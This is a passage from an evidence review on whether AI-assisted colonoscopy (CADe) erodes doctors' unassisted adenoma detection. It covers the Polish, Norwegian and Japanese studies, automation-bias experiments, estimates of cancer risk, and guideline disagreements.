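Both results could also be right if AI weakens unassisted detection only in some doctors or some conditions. The most obvious difference is experience, and doctors who have searched the same way for decades might have more skill to lose. In the Norwegian trial, the odds ratio was lower for experienced doctors than for inexperienced ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*P* about 0.54). It is also unclear why long experience would make a skill more fragile.

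The evidence that starting adenoma detection rate (ADR) explains the different results is weak. At the two Polish centres with the higher starting rates, ADR fell by 10.0 percentage points, from 34.6% to 24.6%. At the other two, it fell by 2.6 points, from 22.3% to 19.7%. But the interval for the difference between these falls runs from −1.5 to 16.3 points, which includes zero, and regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. In Norway, four of the 13 doctors started with an ADR above 36%, and after AI two of them had a lower rate and two had a higher one.

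Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling fades once doctors stop using AI. This would also reconcile the results, because only the Polish doctors were still using AI when researchers measured their unassisted work. In their reply to letters, Budzyń and colleagues blur this distinction by calling their finding reduced performance "following AI withdrawal", which describes the Norwegian design better than their own.

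The timing explanation fits the two main results, but the Japanese study counts against it. Endoscopists in that study also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unassisted detection did not decline over three years. All three results are compatible only if unassisted detection drops early and then recovers, a pattern the Japanese analysis could have missed.

The results could also differ because the studies counted different growths. If doctors had become worse only at finding tiny adenomas, the ADR would fall but the Norwegian measure would hardly change. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland is compatible with this, but the numbers were small, and the researchers did not break down the other adenomas by size.

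Budzyń and colleagues accept that any loss of skill might be greater for sessile serrated lesions, which are flat. Only the Norwegian measure includes these lesions (from 5 millimetres up), so it should have been more sensitive to such a loss. But the lesions may be too small a share of all polyps to change the overall rate much.

Of these explanations, chance combined with some change in the Polish patients requires the fewest untested assumptions. An effect that fades once doctors stop using AI is possible and would matter to hospitals, but so far the evidence for it is mainly the contrast between two studies whose results do not clearly differ.

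### The October 2026 review

Sánchez searched four databases for his review of AI and clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. He rated that evidence a "signal", the second of four grades, below "demonstrated". In his view, the study does not show that any loss is lasting, that it occurs in other specialties or that it comes from a change in thinking rather than in behaviour or organisation.

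That rating is sound, but the count of one study is too low. Sánchez updated his search on 20 August 2026, more than two months after the Norwegian paper appeared and more than a year after the Japanese one. Both papers fit his criteria, which admitted studies of unassisted performance after exposure to AI. He worked alone, chose sources purposively and kept no log of the records he screened, so readers cannot tell whether he missed these papers or excluded them.

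Because of this omission, a reader of the review would learn that the only direct test found harm. With the other two studies included, one of three groups of established endoscopists showed a clear fall in unassisted detection. The Norwegian group showed no significant change, and the Japanese group (53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*) showed no overall decline. Orzeszko and colleagues studied a separate question and found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better without it than those who had learned conventionally.

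None of the three studies had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so counting studies for and against would be a crude way to settle the matter. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura says that studies of deskilling vary too much in length, participants and methods to support definitive conclusions. On the fuller evidence, the claim that routine AI use lowers unassisted detection would still deserve the grade of "signal", though a disputed one.

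## Experiments on attention, reliance on AI and learning

The studies of real colonoscopies counted what doctors found but recorded little about how they searched. Experiments can partly fill that gap, because researchers can track doctors' eyes, deliberately give them wrong advice or remove a tool mid-task. But most of these experiments measure people while they are using AI, and deskilling concerns what they can do without it.

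### How AI could weaken or strengthen a skill

AI could affect visual search most directly. An endoscopist who expects the software to draw a box around any polyp may look at less of the screen, and the habit could persist when the software is off.

Lack of practice is a poor explanation for the Polish result. Skills do need practice, and a doctor who always uses CADe gets none at spotting polyps alone. But after they began using AI, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of the examinations in the analysis without it.

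Feedback from CADe could either strengthen or weaken endoscopists' skills. Endoscopists seldom find out what they have missed, because in everyday practice there is no second examination. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* cites a pooled analysis of studies in which patients had two colonoscopies in a row, which found that about 26% of adenomas were missed. When CADe draws a box around a polyp that the endoscopist has just passed over, they see the mistake at once and could learn to look harder in such places. This is the best reason to think that CADe might strengthen a skill.

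But if the AI marks a polyp before the endoscopist has had a fair chance to notice it, they never learn whether they would have found it alone, and may overestimate how well they search.

Lower motivation is another possibility. People who have got used to help may find the same work more tiring without it and put in less effort, even if they could still do it as well as before.

### Eye movements on colonoscopy videos

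In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) tested how polyp detection software affects visual search. At a German university hospital, they showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 21 people (10 novices and 11 experienced), who wore eye-tracking glasses and pressed a button when they saw a polyp. Seventeen videos contained one polyp each. The other 12 contained none, but the software had marked something in them by mistake.

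Everyone watched the full set twice, three weeks apart, once with boxes from the GI Genius system and once without. Some started with the boxes and others without. Participants knew beforehand which version they would see.

Participants' eyes travelled a median of 248.9 centimetres without CADe and 232.7 centimetres with it, about 6.5% less. In the videos without polyps, where people had to keep searching, the distance fell by 10.6%, from 369.0 to 329.8 centimetres. It fell by about 8% among experienced participants and 3% among novices. These figures cover 17 people, because glasses interfered with the eye tracker for the other four. Troya and colleagues suggest that participants kept their gaze more focused because they were waiting for a detection box to appear.

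The shorter path did no visible harm to detection, as participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps with or without the software. Because they found nearly all of them either way, the test had little room to show a difference in either direction. They made more false identifications with CADe, calling normal tissue a polyp in a median of six videos, compared with four without it.

The software in the experiment marked a polyp after a median of 1.16 seconds, while participants working without it took 2.97 seconds to press the button. Some of that time went on deciding and pressing, so they must have noticed many polyps earlier. Even so, the software's box probably often appeared before participants had made up their minds, which gave them little feedback on whether they would have missed the polyp. The software was also faster on difficult polyps. It took between 3.3 and 6.0 seconds to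 mark the five it was slowest to find. Four of these were also among the five that took unaided participants longest, for which the participants' median times ranged from 5.8 to 19.2 seconds.

People's median time with CADe was 2.90 seconds, almost the same as without it, perhaps because they had to check each box before responding.

None of this shows a lasting change, because the shorter eye movements occurred while the boxes were on the screen or could appear at any moment. The researchers did not compare people's unaided gaze before and after months of using CADe. The three-week gap was meant to stop one viewing from influencing the next. Troya and colleagues mention deskilling only as a possible consequence. Zhou discusses the experiment alongside the Polish study, treats changed gaze as a possible mechanism, and notes that the experiment did not test how exposure to CADe affects later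 performance.

Watching a video is also easier than doing a colonoscopy, because a working endoscopist has to steer the instrument and search the screen at the same time. *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* criticizes studies of recorded clips for this reason, and the project behind it also recorded 80 video segments during live examinations. Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands has completed a study of endoscopists' gaze during live colonoscopy with CADe in 52 patients, according to the registry entry for *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection*, but no results seem to have appeared.

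There is better evidence that gaze affects detection. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a news item from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a trial in which 18 endoscopists did some colonoscopies with a system that tracked their eyes and guided their gaze towards the edge of the screen. Their ADR was 53.3% with the guidance and 39.2% without it, although they spent about the same time searching. That difference of 14 points is more than twice the Polish fall, so a change in where doctors look could plausibly explain a fall as large as the Polish one. But Troya and colleagues reported how far the eyes travelled, and eyes can travel less without neglecting the edge of the screen. Their illustration of where people looked was based on only two participants watching a single video.

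### Doctors given wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias test what doctors do when the machine is wrong. Sánchez considers *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) the clearest of them. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the grades themselves. The first 10 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

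When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group graded more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions incorrectly.

These gaps overstate the harm done by wrong advice. Nobody read the mammograms without advice, so the gap between 82.3% and 45.5% combines the benefit of correct advice with the damage done by wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the researchers acknowledged the lack of readings without advice. The fake system was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than products in clinical use.

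In a smaller eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. When they worked alone, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 39% when they had the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI. This is the closest parallel to an endoscopist passing over a polyp because the AI hasn't drawn a box around it. However, Sánchez notes that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, whereas Troya and colleagues found shorter eye movements across all their videos. The mammography researchers had also deliberately included many AI errors.

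Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025, in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of them the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

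The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. As in the 2023 experiment, the comparison group received good advice rather than none. The course did not remove the problem, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course reduced it.

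People sometimes accept AI recommendations that they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants rated wrong recommendations as less trustworthy than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

The problem is not unique to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

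Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done much better by copying its answers. The trial did not establish why they gained so little, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors accept whatever a model tells them.

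Results from real clinics are more reassuring than those from written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot that prepared assessments for specialists. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received an assessment, and could do little better than guess. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's views wholesale, which should have been detectable in their notes. But the method would not detect an occasional chatbot error that a doctor had adopted.

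All these studies measured how people use advice while they have it, and the studies that included wrong advice measured automation bias. None took the AI away afterwards to test whether doctors had become worse at working alone.

### A treatment that did not work

In July 2026, news reports described doctors who had trusted AI recommendations about a useless treatment. The reports were based on *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), which describes two experiments with physicians recruited through an online survey platform. The first analysis included 105 physicians with an average of 13.1 years of professional experience, and the second included 118 with an average of 10.6 years.

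Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI system had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. At the end the physicians rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was

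effectiveness = recovery rate with the drug − recovery rate without it

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
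| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians made two separate mistakes in the second experiment. They believed the labels, as the gap of about 20 points between the two groups shows. They also believed in the drug, rating it at almost 50 even where the AI had advised low expectations.

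The AI is probably not the only cause of the belief in the drug. It only sorted the patients and never recommended treatment. When most patients recover anyway, observers tend to credit the treatment, with or without AI. Vinas and colleagues had no group of physicians who saw patients without labels, so they cannot separate this illusion from the AI's influence.

A shortage of evidence doesn't explain the ratings well either. In the second experiment, physicians treated an average of about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only six or seven untreated for comparison. But they treated about 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated. That gave them a reasonable basis for noticing that the drug made no difference, yet the average rating was still 47.2.

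The task was artificial because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no medical history to consult. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the system might have been sensible in that position. They had found similar results in an earlier experiment with members of the public, even though its labels were not explicitly attributed to AI, so an authoritative label from any source might have the same effect.

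The experiments measured how much physicians relied on AI and what they learned from experience while its labels were visible. They did not test whether physicians lost existing skills. The results weaken the case that feedback alone will correct over-reliance, because these physicians saw the outcome after every decision. Endoscopists usually don't find out about a polyp that both they and the software missed.

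### Trainees who learn with AI

Trainees can benefit more from a tool that shows them what they overlooked, but their learning may also suffer more if they rely on it to do the looking. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) studied eight Italian radiology residents, who are qualified doctors training as specialists. The residents scored 150 chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 for how badly the disease had affected different parts of the lungs. They worked without AI, with AI that they could consult on demand, and with AI built into the process.

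When they had the choice, the residents consulted the AI in 70% of cases. With its support, they made smaller scoring errors and agreed with each other more. Unlike the inexperienced radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment, they resisted the AI's suggestions when these were clearly wrong. Savardi and colleagues call the work a pilot study.

Despite its title, the study does not settle whether the residents gained or lost skill. It compares their scores with and without the tool. It does not seem to have included a later test, taken without AI, that compared residents who had trained with AI to residents who had trained without it.

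*Learning from the machine* used a design closer to that. Eight radiology residents first read 150 chest X-rays, and the researchers then divided the residents into two groups of similar ability. One group read 200 more with CADe as a second reader, which showed its results after they had made their own reading, while the other read the same 200 without it. This left 150 of the study's 500 X-rays for a final comparison. The paper concludes in its title that AI assistance "is not an effective learning tool" for residents reading chest X-rays. The study failed to find a benefit, which is different from finding harm, and with four people in each group it could easily have missed either.

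Other small studies have found that AI can help trainees learn. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 12 residents learned to grade breast ultrasound images. Those who practised with a computer-aided system scored an average of 52 afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a 2025 review, contrasts two studies of medical students. Students who trained with AI got better at identifying hip fractures, but AI made no significant difference to students learning to read chest X-rays. The hip-fracture group practised on 100 cases and the chest X-ray group on only 15, and the chest X-ray software was less accurate.

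*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomized trials with 3,158 patients. The ADR was 46.2% with CADe and 38.2% without it, and the pooled gain was 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 11.0). The table gives the ADR with CADe divided by the ADR without it, so 1.20 means the rate was 20% higher with CADe.

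| Trial | Endoscopists | Earlier colonoscopies | Ratio of ADRs (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8 novices | 20, all supervised | 1.28 (0.87 to 1.89) |
| Japan | 6 trainees | 0 to 20 | 0.96 (0.77 to 1.18) |
| Hong Kong | 22 trainees | Fewer than 500 | 1.29 (1.12 to 1.49) |
| United States | 16 trainees | Median of 84 in the first year, 468 in the third | 1.16 (0.99 to 1.36) |
| Italy and Switzerland | 10 qualified doctors | Fewer than 2,000 | 1.20 (1.02 to 1.40) |

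The benefit does not follow any clear pattern by experience. It also did not extend to advanced adenomas, which endoscopists found in 9.0% of patients with CADe and 9.3% without it, though the numbers were small. In the Hong Kong trial, trainees also removed harmless tissue more often with CADe (52.1% against 35.0%). Automation bias could explain some of the increase, but trainees who see more polyps of every kind will also see more harmless ones.

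None of the five trials tested the endoscopists in a later period without AI. Such a test would have been hard to interpret because the trials randomized patients, or in the American trial rooms and days, and so did not create one group of trainees who learned with CADe and another who learned without it. A gain while using CADe is weak evidence of how trainees will perform alone. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists' gain apparently ended when the software was removed.

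The question matters because habits formed in training seem to last. The meta-analysis cites a study in which trainees' ADR varied widely, predicted their performance after training and improved little afterwards. If training with CADe made endoscopists worse at searching the colon, they might remain worse for years. The small Kraków study seems to be the only colonoscopy study so far to have followed AI-trained endoscopists into unassisted work, and its results suggested the opposite effect.

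### Giving up sooner once the AI is gone

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested people immediately after taking the AI away. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomized experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. In the first, everyone had 15 fraction problems. The AI group could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar during the first 12, and typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay.

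| Problems done without AI | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could still reach three by asking the AI for the answers. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the AI group kept more weak participants. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference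 in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

How people used the AI may matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said that they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI. The few who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, compared with the control group's 77%, although neither group had any help. The non-users must have differed from the average participant in some other way, such as ability or determination, and the same could be true of those who mainly asked for answers.

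Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why people might give up sooner. One is that quick answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. The other is that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can manage. The experiments did not test either explanation directly.

For experienced doctors, the most useful finding is that the effect appeared quickly, after sessions of about 15 minutes. If doctors react to CADe as these participants did to a chatbot, they would have had ample time to start making less effort during the three months of the Polish study.

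That is a large assumption. The control group had just practised on a dozen problems that many in the AI group had handed over to the AI, so part of the difference may come from missed practice. Missing a dozen repetitions would matter little to someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies. GPT-5 also solved the entire problem, whereas CADe helps with only one part of an examination. The participants had nothing at stake, and the researchers did not check whether the effect lasted even a day.

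For an endoscopist, the nearest equivalent to skipping a problem would be a shorter withdrawal time, the figure missing from the Polish study.

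## What a lower detection rate means for patients

No study of deskilling, including the Polish one, has followed patients long enough to see whether more of them developed cancer. Harm from a missed adenoma would appear years later, as a post-colonoscopy cancer (bowel cancer diagnosed after a colonoscopy that did not find it). Estimating that harm therefore requires combining the deskilling results with separate research on adenoma detection rates and later cancer.

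### From detection rates to cancer

The best-known evidence comes from California. In *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014) analysed 314,872 colonoscopies done by 136 gastroenterologists between 1998 and 2010. They calculated each doctor's ADR from screening examinations, then used cancer registries to identify 712 patients diagnosed with bowel cancer between six months and ten years after a colonoscopy.

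The table divides the doctors into fifths by ADR. One patient followed for ten years contributes ten person-years. The hazard ratio compares each group's cancer rate with that of the lowest-ADR group, after adjustment for differences between patients.

| Doctors' ADR | Cancers per 10,000 person-years | Hazard ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% to 19.1% | 9.8 | 1 |
| 19.1% to 23.9% | 8.6 | 0.93 (0.70 to 1.23) |
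| 23.9% to 28.4% | 8.0 | 0.85 (0.68 to 1.06) |
| 28.4% to 33.5% | 7.0 | 0.70 (0.54 to 0.91) |
| 33.5% to 52.5% | 4.8 | 0.52 (0.39 to 0.69) |

Each extra percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer (hazard ratio 0.97, confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98) and a 5% lower risk of fatal cancer. The 3% figure also held for diagnostic examinations, the kind in the Polish study. Corley and colleagues estimated that doctors who moved from the lowest fifth for ADR to the highest might prevent one cancer over ten years for every 213 colonoscopies. The lowest fifth's rate amounts to 98 cancers per 10,000 patients over ten years, and a 48% reduction would prevent 47 of them, or one per 213 patients. The ten-year estimate is an extrapolation, because half the colonoscopies had less than three years of follow-up.

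Lee's *Time to Increase Adenoma Detection Rate Benchmarks for Screening Colonoscopies* summarizes a larger American study from 2022 that Lee co-authored. The study covered 852,624 colonoscopies by 383 doctors. It again found a 3% lower risk for each additional point of ADR, and found no clear level above which a higher ADR stopped helping.

Both studies compared different doctors. Doctors with a high ADR may also remove polyps more completely or clean the bowel better, so some of the benefit may come from those skills rather than from detecting more adenomas. Deskilling is a change in the same doctor. *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*, by Nastazja Pilonis and colleagues, provides the most relevant evidence on such changes. It followed 485,615 people whom 789 doctors had examined in Poland's screening programme.

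Among doctors who started with an ADR below 26%, the cancer rate was 31.8 per 100,000 person-years for patients of those who improved and 40.7 for patients of those who did not. Among doctors who started above 26%, the rates were similar, at 23.4 and 22.5. But the interval for that second comparison runs from 6.5 fewer cancers with improvement to 8.3 more, so the data are also compatible with a reduction of more than a quarter.

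The 26% threshold comes from screening patients, so it does not directly apply to the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% that Budzyń and colleagues reported in patients who came for diagnosis. A given ADR means something different in each group. Among people with a positive stool test, who have many more adenomas, the benefit of a higher ADR continues at much higher rates. ACP's *Adenoma detection rate after positive FIT associated with interval cancer risk* (2022) describes a Dutch study in which the expected number of cancers over five years was about 2 per 1,000 patients for endoscopists with an ADR of 70%, and more than 4.5 for those with an ADR of 55%. Pilonis and colleagues also put doctors whose ADR stayed level in the same group as any whose ADR fell, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of a fall.

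With those reservations, we can roughly estimate the effect of the Polish result on patients. If the Californian relationship also works in reverse, the 6-point fall in ADR would raise the risk of post-colonoscopy cancer by about 20% (1/0.97⁶ ≈ 1.20). In the Californian group with an ADR in the mid-twenties, about 80 patients in 10,000 would develop such a cancer over ten years, so a 20% rise would add 16. In the Polish screening programme, the rate at an ADR of 26% was only about 27 in 10,000 over ten years, so the same rise would add five or six. Even the higher figure means only about one extra cancer among the 648 patients examined without AI in the second Polish period, but the same increase across a national programme would be a serious loss.

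### When the extra or missing adenomas are tiny

The estimate assumes that the missing adenomas are as dangerous as those that a good endoscopist finds and a poor one misses, which may not be true. A doctor who reaches a high ADR by searching carefully probably finds more growths of every kind, including large and flat ones. Software can raise the ADR mostly by detecting more tiny adenomas, which rarely become dangerous in the short term. Each extra point should then prevent less cancer than the 3% figure implies.

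The trials of CADe support this, though not uniformly. In *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE). They cite the pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials, in which CADe raised the ADR by 8 percentage points. The share of patients with an advanced growth rose much less, from 11.5% to 12.7%, but the increase was still statistically significant (ratio 1.16, confidence interval 1.02 to 1.32).

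The results are less encouraging in patients with a positive stool test, who have the most to gain from better detection. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses an Italian trial with more than 1,000 such patients and a larger trial called CADILLAC. CADe did not increase the detection of advanced growths in either trial. Puig and Pellisé suggest a ceiling effect, in which endoscopists who already search well have few dangerous growths left to find. The Japanese data that worried Henry and East are too doubtful to add much here.

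The same reasoning applies to the adenomas that a deskilled doctor would miss, but the effect on cancer depends on which skills the doctor has lost. If the doctor has only become slower to spot 3-millimetre growths, a 6-point fall might cause far fewer cancers than the estimate above. If the doctor has become less thorough overall, they will also miss large and flat growths, and the full 3% per point could apply. The Polish figures on advanced adenomas are too imprecise to show which has happened.

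ADR also leaves out sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths linked to cancer risk. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 328,416 American colonoscopies in *Sessile Serrated Lesion Detection Rate and Colorectal Cancer Risk and Mortality*. Patients whose doctors were in the top quarter for finding these lesions had a 31% lower risk of post-colonoscopy cancer than those whose doctors were in the bottom quarter. Budzyń and colleagues did not count such lesions, so any harm from missing more of them would add to the estimate.

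### The Oslo simulation

No trial has yet shown whether CADe prevents cancer, so researchers led by the University of Oslo simulated its effects. *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (Hassan, Repici and colleagues, 2025) used a Markov model, which moves imaginary people between health states according to set probabilities. The model followed four groups of 100,000 simulated Europeans aged 60 to 69 for ten years. Two groups had a screening colonoscopy, one with CADe and one without. The other two had a stool test every other year and a colonoscopy if it was positive, again one with CADe and one without.

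The model assumed that everybody took part, that endoscopists varied in skill, and that using CADe raised their ADR. It used observational data from Pilonis and colleagues to estimate how many cancers the higher ADR would prevent.

| Outcome over ten years | Without CADe | With CADe | Difference in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening colonoscopy: bowel cancer | 0.82% | 0.71% | −0.11 (−0.43 to 0.21) |
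| Screening colonoscopy: follow-up colonoscopy | 26.45% | 32.82% | +6.37 (5.8 to 6.9) |
| Stool test first: bowel cancer | 5.82% | 5.77% | −0.05 (−0.33 to 0.15) |
| Stool test first: follow-up colonoscopy | 52.26% | 53.08% | +0.82 (0.38 to 1.26) |

For every 100,000 people screened by colonoscopy, CADe prevented 111 cancers and led to 6,366 more people being sent for follow-up examinations, or about 57 for each cancer prevented. Deaths from bowel cancer fell from 15 to 13 per 10,000. The follow-up burden is much more certain than the benefit, because the intervals for both cancer cases and cancer deaths include zero. Hassan and colleagues rated the certainty of all these results as low and found them sensitive to the assumed effect of CADe on ADR.

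That sensitivity matters for deskilling because, if earlier AI use had weakened the endoscopists in the trials' control groups, the model's gain in ADR would be too large, and so would its benefit. The simulation also compared CADe in every examination with CADe in none, so it does not estimate outcomes for patients whose doctor is used to the software but works without it. As a rough guide, if a gain of 8 points prevents 11 cancers per 10,000 people, a loss of 6 points might cause about 8 cancers per 10,000. That is within the range of 5 to 16 from the observational studies, but the agreement is weak support because the model relies on one of those studies.

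### What the guidelines recommend

In March 2025, three expert panels used this simulation and reached different conclusions. ESGE recommended CADe for screening and for checking people who have had polyps before. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), from a panel convened with the medical journal BMJ, recommended against routine use. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*. The ESGE and BMJ recommendations are both weak, meaning a well-informed patient could reasonably choose otherwise.

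*Same evidence but different recommendations*, a letter from September 2025, attributes the split to how the panels handled uncertainty, what they valued and who sat on them. ESGE's panel had only clinicians. The American panel also had specialists in research methods, and the BMJ panel had both those specialists and patients. The panel with patients gave more weight to anxiety and repeat examinations, but with only three panels this could be a coincidence. ESGE's panel voted 13 to 6, so four changed votes would have reversed the result.

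The guidelines therefore disagree mostly about whether one or two fewer cancers per 1,000 people justify about 64 more people in follow-up. All three came out before the Polish study, so the disagreement is not about AI's effect on doctors' skills. ESGE made no recommendation for patients with symptoms, who made up a large part of the Norwegian study.

Later guidance has been cautious too. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) allows the health service in England to use six products, including those from the Polish and Norwegian studies, for four years while the manufacturers collect evidence. NICE wants data on the type and size of the adenomas found, on post-colonoscopy cancer and on how patients' treatment changes. The cancer data would be valuable, but none of this data would directly measure how doctors perform without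 the software. In the United States, the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE, 2026) invited comments on a draft that also covers how doctors and AI interact. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### How much unassisted work would cancel the benefit

Suppose that CADe adds *g* points to a doctor's ADR when it is on, and that being used to it costs *l* points when it is off. Both are measured from the doctor's ADR before any exposure. If a share *u* of examinations is unassisted, the average ADR changes by

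(1 − *u*) × *g* − *u* × *l*

A doctor's average detection rate falls below its old level once the share of examinations done without the software, *u*, exceeds *g*/(*g* + *l*), where *g* is the gain with the software and *l* is the loss without it. If the gain is 5 percentage points and the loss is 6, this threshold is 5/11, or about 45%. A doctor who started at 28% would then find adenomas in 33% of patients when using the software and 22% when working without it. The average would be 30.8% if one in five examinations were unassisted and 26.4% if three in five were.

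These figures are assumptions. The gain is close to the one at American veterans' hospitals, and the loss is the fall in the Polish study, which may have had little to do with AI. The table includes other values for both. Its smallest gain comes from *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, where the ADR was 38.4% with CADe and 37.7% without it.

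| Gain with AI on | Loss of 1 point with AI off | Loss of 3 points | Loss of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 41% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 points | 83% | 63% | 45% |
| 8 points | 89% | 73% | 57% |

If the loss is only about 1 point, as among the experienced Norwegian doctors, a hospital with a useful system would end up worse than before only if it left the system off most of the time. If the loss is 6 points, using the system only some of the time is risky. In the second Polish period, 47% of the analysed examinations were unassisted, whereas in the survey of doctors who treat American veterans, most respondents reported leaving the software off in fewer than 20% of examinations.

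Two corrections would make the balance less favourable to AI. The 8-point gain comes from randomized trials. If detection rates in their control groups had already fallen by 6 points, the true gain would be 2 points and the break-even share would drop from 57% to 25%. A gained point may also be worth less than a lost one, because the extra adenomas found with the software are mainly tiny. If a gained point prevented half as much cancer as a lost point caused, the 5-point gain would count as 2.5 points and the break-even share would be 29%.

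A hospital's overall ADR can also rise while some patients do worse. If 10% of examinations were unassisted, the hospital in the first example would raise its overall ADR to nearly 32%, but the ADR in the unassisted examinations would be 22% instead of 28%. Patients who had those examinations would be worse off than if the hospital had never bought the software, and they would have no way of knowing.

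### Does unassisted skill still matter?

If the software were always on, *u* would be zero and the loss would never affect a patient. This supports Nabil Chehade's comparison with surgeons who no longer need to open the abdomen. According to Tanner, Chehade said that medicine finds solutions to such problems but has to work towards them. In his example, new techniques had to become good enough to deal with complications before the old skill could safely fade.

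Christine Nellemann, who chairs the Danish Council on Ethics, takes the opposite view. Christensen reports that Nellemann wants doctors to know their trade thoroughly so that they can take over when the technology fails. She compares AI with calculators and mobile phones, which made people worse at mental arithmetic and at remembering telephone numbers. But that comparison supports Chehade's view as much as hers, because most people have accepted those losses and manage well enough.

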